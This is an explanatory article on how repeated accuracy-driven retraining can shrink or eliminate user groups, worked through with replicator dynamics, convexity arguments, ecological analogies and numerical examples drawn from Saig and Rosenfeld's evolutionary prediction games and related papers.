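# How repeated retraining for accuracy can eliminate groups of users

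## How does a retrained model change who uses it?

Many online services depend on a predictive model that the operator periodically retrains on data from current users. If people stay, leave or recommend the service according to how well the model works for them, each version influences who supplies the data for the next. This feedback loop can shrink a group of users, in some mathematical models almost to nothing, without anyone having chosen to exclude them. Much of the mathematics used to study it comes from evolutionary game theory, which grew out of attempts to describe natural selection.

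Speech recognition is the usual example. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, began with a recogniser that is accurate overall but makes many more errors on minority accents, so speakers with those accents become discouraged and stop providing data. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, pointed to Amazon's Alexa and Google Home, which work better for native speakers than for non-native ones.

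### One round of the loop

As an illustration, suppose a speech recogniser has 1,000 users, 800 with a majority accent and 200 with a minority accent. The operator deploys one model for everyone, and it correctly transcribes 95% of requests from majority speakers but only 80% of those from minority speakers. Users it works well for recommend it to their friends, who tend to share their accent, and other users gradually stop using it. When the operator next collects recordings, slightly less than a fifth come from minority speakers.

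The operator then retrains the model to minimize the average error on the new recordings, slightly fewer of which now contain the minority accent. When a change to the model would help one accent at the other's expense, training now favors the majority accent slightly more than before. The new model may well be slightly better for majority speakers and slightly worse for minority speakers, in which case the next round starts with a wider gap in accuracy between the two groups.

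None of this happens if a single model can serve both accents equally well. The loop needs some error that no available model can remove, so that some group has to bear it. This is why Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat accuracy as a scarce resource that groups compete for. Even a small initial imbalance can be enough. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process, under the name "sampling feedback loop", on a recommendation platform that begins with nearly equal numbers from two groups and settles with one reduced to a small fraction of the active users.

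### Groups, shares and average error

Saig and Rosenfeld's formal version starts from ordinary supervised learning. Each user contributes examples, each with features $x$ (a sound recording) and a label $y$ (the word the person spoke). A classifier $h$ predicts the label from the features. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some allowed class of models, the one with the lowest average error on the training sample.

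A group, in this setting, is a set of users whose data come from one fixed distribution, $D_k$ for group $k$. "Fixed" is a real restriction: speakers do not adapt their pronunciation to the machine, and the mix of people within a group does not change. A group's share $p_k$ is its fraction of all current users. The whole population is then a mixture,

$$D_p = \sum_k p_k D_k,$$

which means that one can draw a random example by first picking a group with probability equal to its share and then picking an example from that group. Only the shares move over time. Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that real people rarely belong to exactly one group, and that an individual's behaviour need not follow the average accuracy of their group very closely.

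A classifier's accuracy on the mixture is the average of its accuracies on the groups, weighted by their shares. For the recogniser above, it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. This weighting puts a small group in a weak position. With an 80/20 split, a change to the model that cuts the majority's error by one percentage point lowers the average error even if it raises the minority's by almost four. ERM favours the majority accent only because its speakers account for more of the average.

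A group's fitness, a term from biology, determines whether its share grows. Here the fitness $F_k(p)$ of group $k$ is the expected accuracy for its members of a model trained on a population with shares $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$, where $K$ is the number of groups. The expectation is needed because training samples are random. A group's fitness therefore depends on who else uses the service, even though members of different groups may affect each other only through the training data.

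### From invitations to the replicator equation

Working out how accuracy affects each group's share of users requires an assumption about how users behave. Saig and Rosenfeld's simplest is an invitation model, in which each user receives $L$ predictions a day, say three. After a correct prediction, the user invites a peer from the same group with probability $a$. Whether or not the prediction was correct, the user leaves with probability $b$ per interaction, because of some friction or a better alternative elsewhere. In this model, a wrong prediction therefore removes a chance of an invitation but does not directly cause anyone to leave.

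If group $k$ has $N_k$ members and the current model has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_k(h)$ on them, each member brings in on average $La\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h)$ new users a day, and the group loses a fraction $Lb$ of its members. The expected headcount a day later is

$$N_k(t+1) = \left[1 + L\left(a\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - b\right)\right] N_k(t).$$

Shortening the time step turns this into a differential equation, $dN_k/dt = g_k N_k$, with growth rate $g_k = L(a\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - b)$.

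The share is $p_k = N_k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of users. By the quotient rule, its rate of change is $p_k$ times the difference between the group's growth rate and the growth rate of the whole population. The second of these rates is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by share, which gives

$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = p_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j p_j g_j\Big) = La\,p_k\left(\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - \mathrm{acc}_p(h)\right),$$

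where $\mathrm{acc}_p(h)$ is the accuracy over the whole population. The term $Lb$ occurs both in the group's rate and in the average, so it cancels. The factor $La$ affects only the speed, and with a suitable unit of time it disappears too. What remains is the replicator equation, a standard equation of evolutionary theory:

$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = p_k\left(F_k(p) - \bar F(p)\right),$$

with $\bar F(p)$ the average fitness. A share grows if the group's accuracy is above the current average and shrinks if it is below, in proportion to its size and to the difference.

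The cancellation of $b$ is easy to pass over, and it matters for what "exclusion" means later. Take the recogniser again, with $L = 3$ and $a = 0.02$, and compare a low leaving rate with a higher one:

| | Start | One day later, $b = 0.01$ | One day later, $b = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accent, expected users | 800 | 821.6 | 797.6 |
| Minority accent, expected users | 200 | 203.6 | 197.6 |
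| Minority share | 20% | 19.86% | 19.86% |

Both groups grow at the low leaving rate and shrink at the higher one, but the minority's share falls by almost the same amount in both cases. A group's headcount can therefore rise while its share of a growing service falls toward a negligible level. The share matters for training because it sets the group's weight in the average error, though the people concerned may more naturally worry about the headcount.

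The cancellation also depends on $b$ being the same for everyone. If minority speakers have a good rival product and leave faster, equal accuracy no longer gives equal growth. Saig and Rosenfeld allow for this with retention functions, which turn a group's accuracy into its tendency to stay and may differ between groups. The invitation model also has no arrivals, meaning new users who join at a rate that does not depend on the model's performance.

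People can't switch accents to join a group that seems to be doing well, but in other settings they do change groups, and imitation leads to the same equation. On a media platform, for example, producers choose between making short and long videos. A producer's expected profit depends on how accurately the platform matches that kind of video to viewers, minus the cost of making it. Occasionally, a producer compares profits with a competitor and, if the competitor's strategy earns more, switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference. The number of producers stays constant while the split between strategies changes. When there are many producers, this split follows the replicator equation, with profit as fitness.

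An advertising budget can change in the same way. A firm with one campaign per demographic repeatedly multiplies each campaign's share of the budget by a constant slightly above one, raised to the power of that campaign's return, then rescales the shares to add up to one. As the constant approaches one, this rule also becomes the replicator equation.

### Equilibrium, stability, exclusion and coexistence

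Under the replicator equation, the shares stop changing when every group still present has the same fitness. Saig and Rosenfeld define equilibrium a little more strictly, as a Nash equilibrium, which also requires that no absent group would have a higher fitness than those present. If a service has only majority speakers, its shares stay fixed under the replicator equation, however well the model would work for people with the missing accent, because none of them are there to invite others. This is a Nash equilibrium only if people with the missing accent would have no higher fitness than the majority.

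An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose two accents are mirror images of each other, equally hard to recognise, and each has half the users. A model that treats them evenly is equally accurate on both, so the shares stay the same and the even split is an equilibrium. Now a few extra speakers of one accent join. If the retrained model serves the smaller group better, the shares move back, so the equilibrium is stable. If it serves the larger group better, that group grows further and the equilibrium is unstable. The replicator equation also has resting points that are not Nash equilibria. These are all unstable, so a population will not stay at one for long if anything disturbs it.

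Exclusion means that a group's share tends to zero. In the equation, a positive share never reaches zero, so exclusion describes the long run. Saig and Rosenfeld stress that it gives no information about any particular date. Coexistence means a resting state in which at least two groups keep positive shares.

Under these definitions, the groups that survive at any equilibrium all have the same expected accuracy, which is a common criterion of fairness. An auditor who measured accuracy among current users would therefore find no disparity, even if retraining had driven out another group years earlier. Saig and Rosenfeld raise the possibility that this has happened in systems that look fair today.

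### Where the term "competitive exclusion" comes from

The name comes from ecology. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two species that do not interbreed live in the same place in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually displaces the other. Ecologists had often credited the idea to Georgy Gause, who grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food in the 1930s and saw one replace the other. Hardin thought the credit scarcely justified, since Gause had drawn no such general conclusion and the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated the idea clearly in 1904. Hardin illustrated the principle with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2% compound interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates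 one million, taking from each in proportion to his holdings. In time the second depositor has all the money. The confiscations don't affect this outcome because they leave the ratio between the accounts unchanged, which is also why the leaving rate $b$ drops out of the equation for shares. The bank's interest rates are constant, however, whereas retraining makes a group's growth rate depend on the current shares.

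### How the theory developed

Hashimoto and colleagues largely shaped how machine learning researchers now frame this problem. They called low average error combined with high error for a small group "representation disparity", and its growth over time "disparity amplification". In their model, each round's users are those the service has retained plus a constant number of newcomers. The fraction of a group that stays falls as the group's error rises, and the operator retrains by ERM on the resulting population. They proved that even a perfectly fair balance, with equal numbers and equal error in every group, is unstable if reducing one group's error raises the others' by enough. The proof covers only small departures from that balance, so it does not establish where the population ends up.

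Zhang and colleagues modeled two groups over an unlimited number of rounds. They assumed that when a group's share rises, the operator's next decision rule retains more of that group and fewer of the other. Under this assumption, and with some restrictions on the initial headcounts, a share that starts to fall keeps falling. They also allowed users to respond to something other than accuracy, such as whether a lender approves their loan, and showed that the decline can persist when the operator imposes some common fairness rules.

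Other papers use different set-ups. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models several services, and groups divide their participation among them according to the error they experience. In *Stay or Stray* (2026), a classifier keeps learning as members of a majority group and a niche group arrive, and the groups' arrival rates evolve together with the classifier.

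In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (NeurIPS 2025), Saig and Rosenfeld kept the single service but left out newcomers. This let them cover any number of groups, and any continuous user behaviour that moves shares towards higher fitness and stops only at equilibrium. They proved that if the operator always deploys the most accurate model in the allowed class, and no two groups have the same best model, exactly one group survives at every stable equilibrium.

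## Why does the most accurate model leave only one group?

A group can disappear even if the operator never retrains. Suppose the company behind the speech recogniser trains one model and keeps it, so that accuracy stays at 95% for the majority accent and 80% for the minority accent, whatever happens to the mix of users. Each group's fitness is then a constant, and under the replicator equation the ratio between the two shares grows exponentially:

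$$\frac{p_A(t)}{p_B(t)} = \frac{p_A(0)}{p_B(0)}\,e^{(\mathrm{acc}_A-\mathrm{acc}_B)\,t}.$$

Here the ratio starts at 4 to 1 and grows by about 16% per unit of time, without limit, so the minority's share tends to zero. The starting shares affect only how long this takes. If 99% of the first users had the minority accent and the model still worked better for the majority accent, the minority accent's share would eventually fall to almost zero. Hardin's savings bank example works the same way, with interest rates in place of accuracies.

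Saig and Rosenfeld prove this for any number of groups and for a model from any learning algorithm, good or bad. The survivors are the groups with the highest accuracy under the initial model, which usually means a single group, since exact ties are rare. They also prove that overall accuracy never falls along the way. For the recogniser it rises from 92% to 95%, although nobody has touched the model. Under the replicator equation the rate of increase is

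$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k=\sum_k p_k\left(\mathrm{acc}_k-\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\right)^2,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the current average. The right-hand side is the variance of accuracy across groups, so the average improves fastest when the model treats its users most unequally. Ronald Fisher found a similar rule in population genetics, where natural selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness.

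Retraining makes possible an equilibrium at which the latest model is equally accurate for several groups, which a frozen model almost never allows. Saig and Rosenfeld's main theorem settles whether a population would ever stay at such an equilibrium under the best possible training.

### The theorem for repeated retraining

Fix an allowed class of models. At every moment the operator deploys the oracle classifier $h_p$, the model in the class with the highest true accuracy on the current population, whose shares are $p$. Theorem 1 then makes four claims:

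1. Overall accuracy on the current population never falls over time.
2. At least one stable equilibrium exists, and there may be several.
3. Every stable equilibrium has exactly one surviving group.
4. Equilibria with two or more groups may exist, but they are all unstable.

Some of the assumptions concern the models. A best model must exist for every mix of users, and if several models tie for best, the operator must choose among them consistently. No two groups may have the same best model, because two groups that share one can survive together if it is equally accurate for both. The accuracy for each group must also change continuously as the mix of users changes.

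Continuity can fail in simple cases. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, some users have the value −1 and the rest have the value 1. The model must give everyone the same number, and its error for each user is the distance between that number and the user's value. If the two groups are the same size, 0 is as good as any other answer between −1 and 1. If the first group is even slightly larger, the best answer jumps to −1. The theorem doesn't cover such jumps, and neither does most of the game theory behind it.

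The remaining assumptions concern users. The speed at which the shares move must itself depend continuously on the shares, and the shares may come to rest only at Nash equilibria. The third condition, which game theorists call positive correlation, is that

$$\sum_k F_k(p)\,\frac{dp_k}{dt}>0$$

whenever the shares are moving. Since the changes in shares add up to zero, this means that on balance users are shifting from groups with lower accuracy to groups with higher accuracy. It does not require every group with above-average accuracy to grow at every moment. The replicator equation has positive correlation, and its extra, unstable resting points do no harm to the theorem. None of these conditions determines how fast the population moves.

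### A two-group example

An invented example with two groups, A and B, makes it possible to check each step with simple arithmetic. The operator has one adjustable setting $s$ between 0 and 1. Group A does best at $s=0$ and group B at $s=1$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(s)=0.98-0.2s^2,\qquad \mathrm{acc}_B(s)=0.98-0.2(1-s)^2.$$

A group has a 2% error even at its own ideal setting, and no model in the class can do better. At the other group's ideal setting, its error rises to 22%.

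Write $p$ for A's share, so that B's share is $1-p$. Overall accuracy is

$$p\,(0.98-0.2s^2)+(1-p)\left(0.98-0.2(1-s)^2\right).$$

Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-0.4ps+0.4(1-p)(1-s)$, which is zero at $s=1-p$. The best setting therefore moves in step with the shares. If A has 60% of the users, the operator chooses $s=0.4$, somewhat nearer A's ideal than B's. Substituting $s=1-p$ gives each group's fitness,

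$$F_A(p)=0.98-0.2(1-p)^2,\qquad F_B(p)=0.98-0.2p^2,$$

and the best overall accuracy anyone can achieve with these users,

$$f(p)=0.98-0.2\,p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.6$ the accuracies are 0.948 for A and 0.908 for B, and 0.932 overall. The gap between the groups is $F_A-F_B=0.2(2p-1)$, which always favors the larger group, so that group grows. An even split is an equilibrium with an accuracy of 0.93 for both groups, but it is unstable because one extra user in either group makes that group grow. The two stable equilibria are $p=1$ and $p=0$, where the surviving group has an accuracy of 0.98. Each group has lower accuracy at an even split than when it is alone, so the coexistence at $p=0.5$ is not mutualism.

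Saig and Rosenfeld's own example places two groups of data points in a plane and separates the labels with the best straight line. When group A has 70% of the users, the line is about 97% accurate for A and 78% for B. There are again three equilibria: the two single-group states, which are stable, and an even split, which is unstable.

### The best achievable accuracy is a convex curve

In the example, the curve $f(p)$ is U-shaped, with a value of 0.98 at both ends and 0.93 in the middle. The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the fact that this curve can never bulge upwards, whatever the groups or the class of models.

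Take a single model and hold it fixed. Its overall accuracy is the usual weighted average:

$$\mathrm{acc}_p(h)=\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h).$$

With two groups, the graph of this against $p$ is a straight line, from the model's accuracy on B at $p=0$ to its accuracy on A at $p=1$. The setting $s=0.4$, for example, has the line $0.908+0.04p$. Every other model in the class has a line of its own, some steep, some nearly flat. At each value of $p$, the oracle classifier is the model whose line is highest, so the curve $f(p)$ runs along the top of all the lines:

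$$f(p)=\max_h\,\mathrm{acc}_p(h).$$

A curve of this kind is always convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. To see why, mix two populations $p$ and $q$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and let $h^*$ be the best model for the mixture. Then

$$f(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)=\lambda\,\mathrm{acc}_p(h^*)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{acc}_q(h^*)\le\lambda f(p)+(1-\lambda)f(q).$$

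The inequality holds because $h^*$ can't be more accurate on $p$ than the best model for $p$, or more accurate on $q$ than the best model for $q$. So one model for a pooled population is never more accurate on average than two models, each fitted to its own part. The argument holds for any data and models, provided the operator finds the true optimum.

Where the curve is smooth, its slope at $p$ is the accuracy gap $\mathrm{acc}_A(h_p)-\mathrm{acc}_B(h_p)$. This is the slope of the line belonging to $h_p$, which is tangent to the curve because it touches the curve at $p$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. In the example, differentiating $f$ gives $0.2(2p-1)$, the same gap as before. With more than two groups, shifting a little share from group $j$ to group $i$ changes $f$ at the rate $F_i(p)-F_j(p)$.

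The operator's adjustments to the model don't appear in this slope because $h_p$ is already the best model at $p$, so a slight change to it has almost no effect on overall accuracy. Suppose A's share rises from 0.6 to 0.61. If the operator leaves the setting alone, overall accuracy rises by 0.0004 because more users belong to the better-served group. Retraining adds only another 0.00002.

Convexity also explains why a group benefits from its own growth. The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, so A's lead over B never shrinks as A's share rises. Saig and Rosenfeld show that with two groups, A's accuracy can't fall and B's can't rise. Suppose A's share increased and the new best model were less accurate for A. It would have to be more accurate for B, or the old model would still be better. But the old model was at least as good overall when A had less weight, so it must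 be better now that A has more.

Zhang and colleagues assumed this feedback in their theorem on shrinking groups. They then showed that the assumption holds if users leave because of the same loss that the operator minimises, as long as each group's loss changes whenever its share does.

### Climbing to a corner

Since the slope of $f$ in any direction is a difference in fitness, users who shift towards better-served groups are moving uphill on $f$. Game theorists call such a function a potential. Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, developed the theory for very large populations, with commuters choosing routes through a road network as one of his examples. He proved that any process with positive correlation climbs the potential. By the chain rule,

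$$\frac{df}{dt}=\sum_k F_k(p)\,\frac{dp_k}{dt},$$

and positive correlation makes the right-hand side positive whenever the shares are moving. This proves the first claim of Theorem 1, that accuracy on the current population never falls.

The process may be easier to picture in separate rounds. Between training runs, users shift towards the groups that the current model serves better, which raises the model's average accuracy. The operator then retrains, which cannot lower the average because the operator could keep the old model. In the example, if A's share rises from 0.6 to 0.7 before the next training run, overall accuracy rises from 0.932 to 0.936, and retraining raises it to 0.938.

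A potential need not measure anything the people in the system care about. For Sandholm's commuters, it generally differs from their total travel time, so a process that increases it can end in wasteful traffic. Sandholm proved that potential and total payoff are proportional in games he calls homogeneous, where multiplying all the headcounts by a constant multiplies every payoff by the same power of that constant. Accuracy under an oracle classifier meets this condition, because doubling every group leaves the best model, and therefore each group's accuracy, unchanged. Here the potential is the average accuracy of current users.

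The third and fourth claims follow from the convexity of $f$. In any state with at least two groups, a small amount of share can shift from one group to another, or the same amount can shift the other way. By convexity, the average of $f$ at the two shifted states is at least as high as $f$ at the original state, so at least one of the shifted states is no less accurate than the original. If a disturbance moves the population to that state, it can't return to the original, because accuracy strictly rises whenever the shares are moving. No state with two or more groups can therefore be stable.

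A mixed state can still be an equilibrium. In the example, the even split is at the bottom of the U, where the curve is flat, so the population stays there if nothing disturbs it. But the population moves up the curve whenever there is a slope, so any small shift away from the even split grows. Sandholm draws the same distinction for potential games in general, where every local maximum of the potential is an equilibrium but some equilibria are not maxima.

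The second claim needs a state that does attract nearby states. Let group $k$ be the group whose own best model, trained for that group alone, has the highest accuracy. When group $k$ makes up the whole population, the operator deploys group $k$'s best model. Any other group's accuracy under this model is at most what its own best model would achieve, which is no higher than group $k$'s accuracy. All three accuracies could be equal only if the two groups shared a best model, and the assumptions rule that out. Group $k$ therefore has strictly higher accuracy than any other group when it makes up the whole population and, by continuity, when it makes up nearly all of it. If a few users from other groups arrive, their share of the population will shrink back towards zero.

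Saig and Rosenfeld reach both claims more directly by using Sandholm's result that the stable states are exactly the local maxima of the potential. Their potential is convex and no two groups share a best model, so every local maximum is a corner, a state with a single group.

### Three or more groups

Sandholm shows that every two-strategy game, and so the two-group example, has a potential, which comes from adding up the difference in payoffs from one end of the line to the other. Coexistence is ruled out because this potential is convex. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, contrasts two simple games. In a coordination game, a strategy's payoff rises as more people use it, and incentives push the population away from the mixed equilibrium to one of the extremes. In Hawk and Dove, incentives push the population inwards, to a stable mixture. The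 two-group example behaves like the coordination game.

Under oracle retraining, three or more groups of users cannot keep growing and shrinking in a repeating cycle. Accuracy would have to rise throughout the cycle, but the population would end up back at its starting point, where accuracy would be the same as before. Such cycles can occur in rock-paper-scissors, where a population of mostly rock players favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may never settle, depending on how players revise their choices. Without oracle retraining, three groups of users might cycle in the same way if each benefited when a particular rival was large.

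This happens because the groups affect one another symmetrically. Sandholm shows that, for smooth payoffs, a potential exists exactly when adding members to group $i$ changes group $j$'s payoff by as much as adding the same number to group $j$ changes group $i$'s. In the two-group example with 600 A users and 400 B users, ten extra A users would lower B's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, and ten extra B users would lower A's by the same amount. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this symmetry because extra paper players hurt rock players, while extra rock players help paper players.

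Saig and Rosenfeld also work out a three-group case. The possible shares form a triangle, with only one group present at each corner, and the best achievable accuracy is a surface above it that curves upwards to the corners. The replicator equation has seven resting points. The three corners are stable, and the other four points are unstable. One of these four is inside the triangle, where all three groups have equal accuracy, and there is one on each side, where two groups balance while the third is absent.

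### Rising accuracy, changing users

The operator measures accuracy on a population that keeps changing, so the first claim of Theorem 1 is not necessarily good news for users. The table follows the two-group example from the original mix of 60% A and 40% B until B disappears. Its last column gives each model's accuracy on that original mix.

| A's share | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Accuracy on current users | Accuracy on the original mix |
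|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| 0.7 | 0.962 | 0.882 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| 0.8 | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| 0.9 | 0.978 | 0.818 | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Tending to 1 | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.980 | 0.900 |

An operator who tracked accuracy on current users would see it rise from 93.2% to 98%. Over the same period, accuracy on the original mix of users falls to 90%. Accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points for group A, which made up 60% of the original users, and falls by 12.8 points for group B, which made up the other 40%. B has left by the end, but the model would be wrong more than a fifth of the time for a member who returned.

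Other numbers would usually produce the same decline in the last column. The first model was, by definition, the most accurate in its class for the original mix of users, so no later model from that class can do better on that mix. A later model will usually do worse, because the operator has fitted it to different people. Under oracle retraining, any rise in measured accuracy above the starting figure therefore depends on a change in who is counted.

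Group B would still disappear even if the operator never retrained the model and kept the first setting, $s=0.4$, because B's accuracy would remain at 0.908 against A's 0.948. Measured accuracy would rise only to 0.948, and accuracy on the original mix of users would stay at 0.932. Retraining raises accuracy for the users who remain at the end by 3.2 percentage points, but it makes the model steadily worse for B as that group leaves.

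The original mix of users is not always the right basis for measuring accuracy. Some former members of B may have found a service that works better for them, so the old one's accuracy for them no longer matters much to them. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* covers this situation with nearly identical mathematics. In its model, each group has a fixed weight in the total and divides its time among several services, and the average error over everyone, whichever services they use, never rises. The model can include a dummy service that never changes, so that people who give up altogether still count toward the average.

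The lowest achievable total error is a concave function of how users are divided among services, the mirror image of the convex accuracy curve. Its isolated low points are again at corners, where each group uses only one service. A group that leaves one service moves to another, so the overall population stays the same while total error falls. In a simulation with three equal groups and two services, total error never increased, but the average error of an individual service sometimes did. A service's own figures can therefore get worse while users as a whole are better served, just as the single service in the two-group example can report steady improvement while its accuracy for its original users declines.

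## Which group disappears, and when does the result fail?

Theorem 1 allows only one group to survive at a stable equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one. With a frozen model, the group that the model serves best survives, and the starting shares matter only through the data used to train it. With retraining, the shares also influence every later model. In the two-group example, A's lead is $0.2(2p-1)$, which is positive when A is the larger group and negative when it is the smaller. B therefore disappears if A starts with 51%, and A disappears if it starts with 49%. The groups are mirror images, so their data doesn't favor either one.

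Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar case. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations then left slightly fewer data points from one group, and retraining favored the other. After 500 rounds, almost all the data came from the favored group.

A group that makes up all of a service's users can remain dominant when a few outsiders join if the model trained for that group alone is more accurate for its own members than for anyone else. Both groups in the example meet this condition, since each group's model is 98% accurate for its own members and 78% accurate for the other group. At least one group always meets it, but a group whose data are hard to predict may not. Suppose B's data were noisier, so that its accuracy at its ideal setting was 0.88 instead of 0.98. A's lead in accuracy would become $0.10+0.2(2p-1)$, which is zero at $p=0.25$, so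 B would survive only if it started with more than 75% of the users. If B's best accuracy were below 0.78, even a model fitted entirely to B would be more accurate for A, and B would disappear whenever A started with any users at all. Saig and Rosenfeld include a game of this kind, with a single equilibrium, in their catalogue of two-group outcomes.

The group that survives may not be the one the operator could serve best. If the noisier B starts with 80% of the users, overall accuracy rises from 0.868 to 0.88 as A disappears. If A had survived instead, overall accuracy would have reached 0.98. Saig and Rosenfeld suggest that exclusion can be desirable when the "groups" are competing technical standards, such as video formats, and everyone gains from settling on the best one, though retraining doesn't guarantee that the best one survives.

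### Survival of the fittest, or of the most numerous?

Saig and Rosenfeld read their theorem as a form of "survival of the fittest", in which retraining makes the groups that are fittest at the start more dominant. With two groups this is correct, as long as fitness means accuracy under the first model. A's accuracy relative to B's never falls as A's share grows, so the group that starts ahead stays ahead. But the first model depends on the starting shares. When B, the noisier group, has 80% of the users, it starts with an accuracy of 0.872 against A's 0.852 only because it is so large.

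With three groups, the one with the highest initial fitness can be eliminated. Suppose A does best at $s=0$, B at $s=0.4$ and C at $s=1$, with the same penalty as before for distance from the ideal. The best setting is then the average of the three ideals, weighted by share. If A has 78% of the users, B 2% and C 20%, the operator chooses $s=0.208$, which is slightly closer to B's ideal than to A's. Accuracy is 97.3% for B, 97.1% for A and 85.5% for C. B leads only because C's users keep the setting above 0.2. C's share falls quickly, which moves the setting towards zero. Once the setting drops below 0.2, the model is most accurate for A, and A then displaces both other groups.

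Ecologists have separate names for these two ways that only one group can survive. In *An Explicitly Spatial Version of the Lotka–Volterra Model with Interspecific Competition*, Neuhauser and Pacala (1999) list three outcomes for the standard equations of two competing species. The species can coexist if competition within each species matters more than competition between them. In competitive exclusion, one species is the stronger competitor and displaces the other. In founder control, competition between the species matters more than competition within them, and the starting densities determine which one survives. In these terms, any one frozen model produces competitive exclusion because it favors the same group at every mix of users, whereas oracle retraining in the two-group example produces founder control.

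Both effects can be present at once. Let $d$ be the part of A's advantage that does not depend on the shares, such as the 0.10 it gains when B's data are noisier. Then

$$F_A-F_B=d+0.2(2p-1).$$

The second term always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If $d$ is outside that range, the same group wins from every mixed start. If $d$ is inside it, there is a tipping point at $p=0.5-2.5d$, and which group wins depends on the starting shares. Stable coexistence would require A's lead to shrink as A grew, which can't happen because the accuracy curve is convex.

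*Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* (Grainger, Letten and colleagues, 2019) made a similar separation for four yeast strains that live in flower nectar. The researchers introduced each strain into established populations of the others, in synthetic nectars that differed in sugar and acidity. In 19 of the 32 combinations of strains and nectars analyzed, one strain could invade the other, and in the remaining 13 neither could. Fewer than half of these classifications were statistically significant. The strains had a consistent ranking, and none ever invaded a higher-ranked one. But once established, a lower-ranked strain could sometimes keep a higher-ranked one out, much as the noisier B can keep A out if it has more than three-quarters of the users. This happened more often in sugary nectar, which narrowed the strains' fitness differences. That corresponds to moving $d$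 closer to zero in the formula above.

Ecologists call this kind of outcome a priority effect, and *Density Dependence Promotes Species Coexistence and Provides a Unifying Explanation* uses the phrase "first-come-first-survive". Arrival order matters less than these names suggest. Zou and Rudolf (2023) explain in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects* that in the classical theory, early arrival helps a species only by giving it a numerical advantage, and that many experimenters simply start with unequal numbers. Similarly, joining a service first does not help a group if another group has since outgrown it.

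### How a majority can lose

Groups may also differ in how much accuracy they need. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same retention function for every group, while Saig and Rosenfeld give each group its own function $\nu_k$ and use $\nu_k(\mathrm{acc}_k)$ as the group's fitness. A simple choice is $\nu_k(x)=x-b_k$, where $b_k$ is larger for groups whose users need more accuracy to keep using the service.

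Suppose A's users require 0.05 more accuracy than B's. Then $d=-0.05$, and the tipping point moves from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.625$, above A's initial 60% share of the users. The first model is more accurate for A (0.948) than for B (0.908), but subtracting the extra requirement reduces A's fitness to 0.898, which is lower than B's. A therefore shrinks even though it starts as the majority. Retraining then moves the model towards B, and A disappears.

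On the way, accuracy on current users falls from 0.932 to 0.930 at an even split, then rises to 0.98. The first claim of Theorem 1 therefore no longer holds for accuracy. In Saig and Rosenfeld's extended version, average fitness, $\sum_k p_k\nu_k(\mathrm{acc}_k)$, never falls.

A small difference in behavior can change which group disappears. In the invitation model, users invite someone with probability $a=0.02$ after a correct prediction, so an extra 0.05 of accuracy adds only 0.001 invitations per interaction. An increase of 0.001 in the leaving rate cancels that gain. In the table, B's leaving rate is fixed at 1.0% per interaction and A's varies.

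| A's leaving rate per interaction | Extra accuracy A needs to match B's growth | Starting share A must exceed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1% | 0.05 | 62.5% |
| 1.2% | 0.10 | 75% |
| 1.4% | 0.20 | 100% |

In the last row, A disappears from every mixed start. Accuracy affects growth only through invitations, which are rare, so a slightly better alternative elsewhere for A's members can outweigh a large advantage in accuracy.

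For two groups, Saig and Rosenfeld's extension covers any continuous, strictly increasing retention functions. With these functions, A's lead in fitness may shrink as its share grows, but it can change sign only from negative to positive. Stable coexistence would need the opposite change.

With three or more groups, the extension covers only straight lines with the same slope and separate offsets, $\nu_k(x)=ax-b_k$. In the invitation model, leaving rates may then differ between groups, but members of every group must be equally likely to invite someone after a correct prediction. If group A invites twice as often as group B, its slope is twice as steep, and adding members to A no longer changes B's fitness by as much as adding members to B changes A's. The proof requires these two effects to be equal in order to construct a potential, and without a potential it does not rule out stable mixtures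 or repeating cycles.

One part of the result still holds for any increasing functions. If there are no exact ties, at least one single-group state is stable, by the earlier argument with fitness in place of accuracy.

All of this assumes that users want accurate predictions, but a borrower who is going to default may prefer a lender that wrongly predicts repayment. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) lists this assumption and the absence of competing institutions as restrictions of Saig and Rosenfeld's model. Zhang and colleagues also considered users who leave in response to the false negative rate, which is the share of positive cases that the model wrongly labels negative. Two groups with the same overall accuracy can then leave at different rates, so no increasing function of accuracy can describe how users respond to the model's errors.

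### Groups that can share a model

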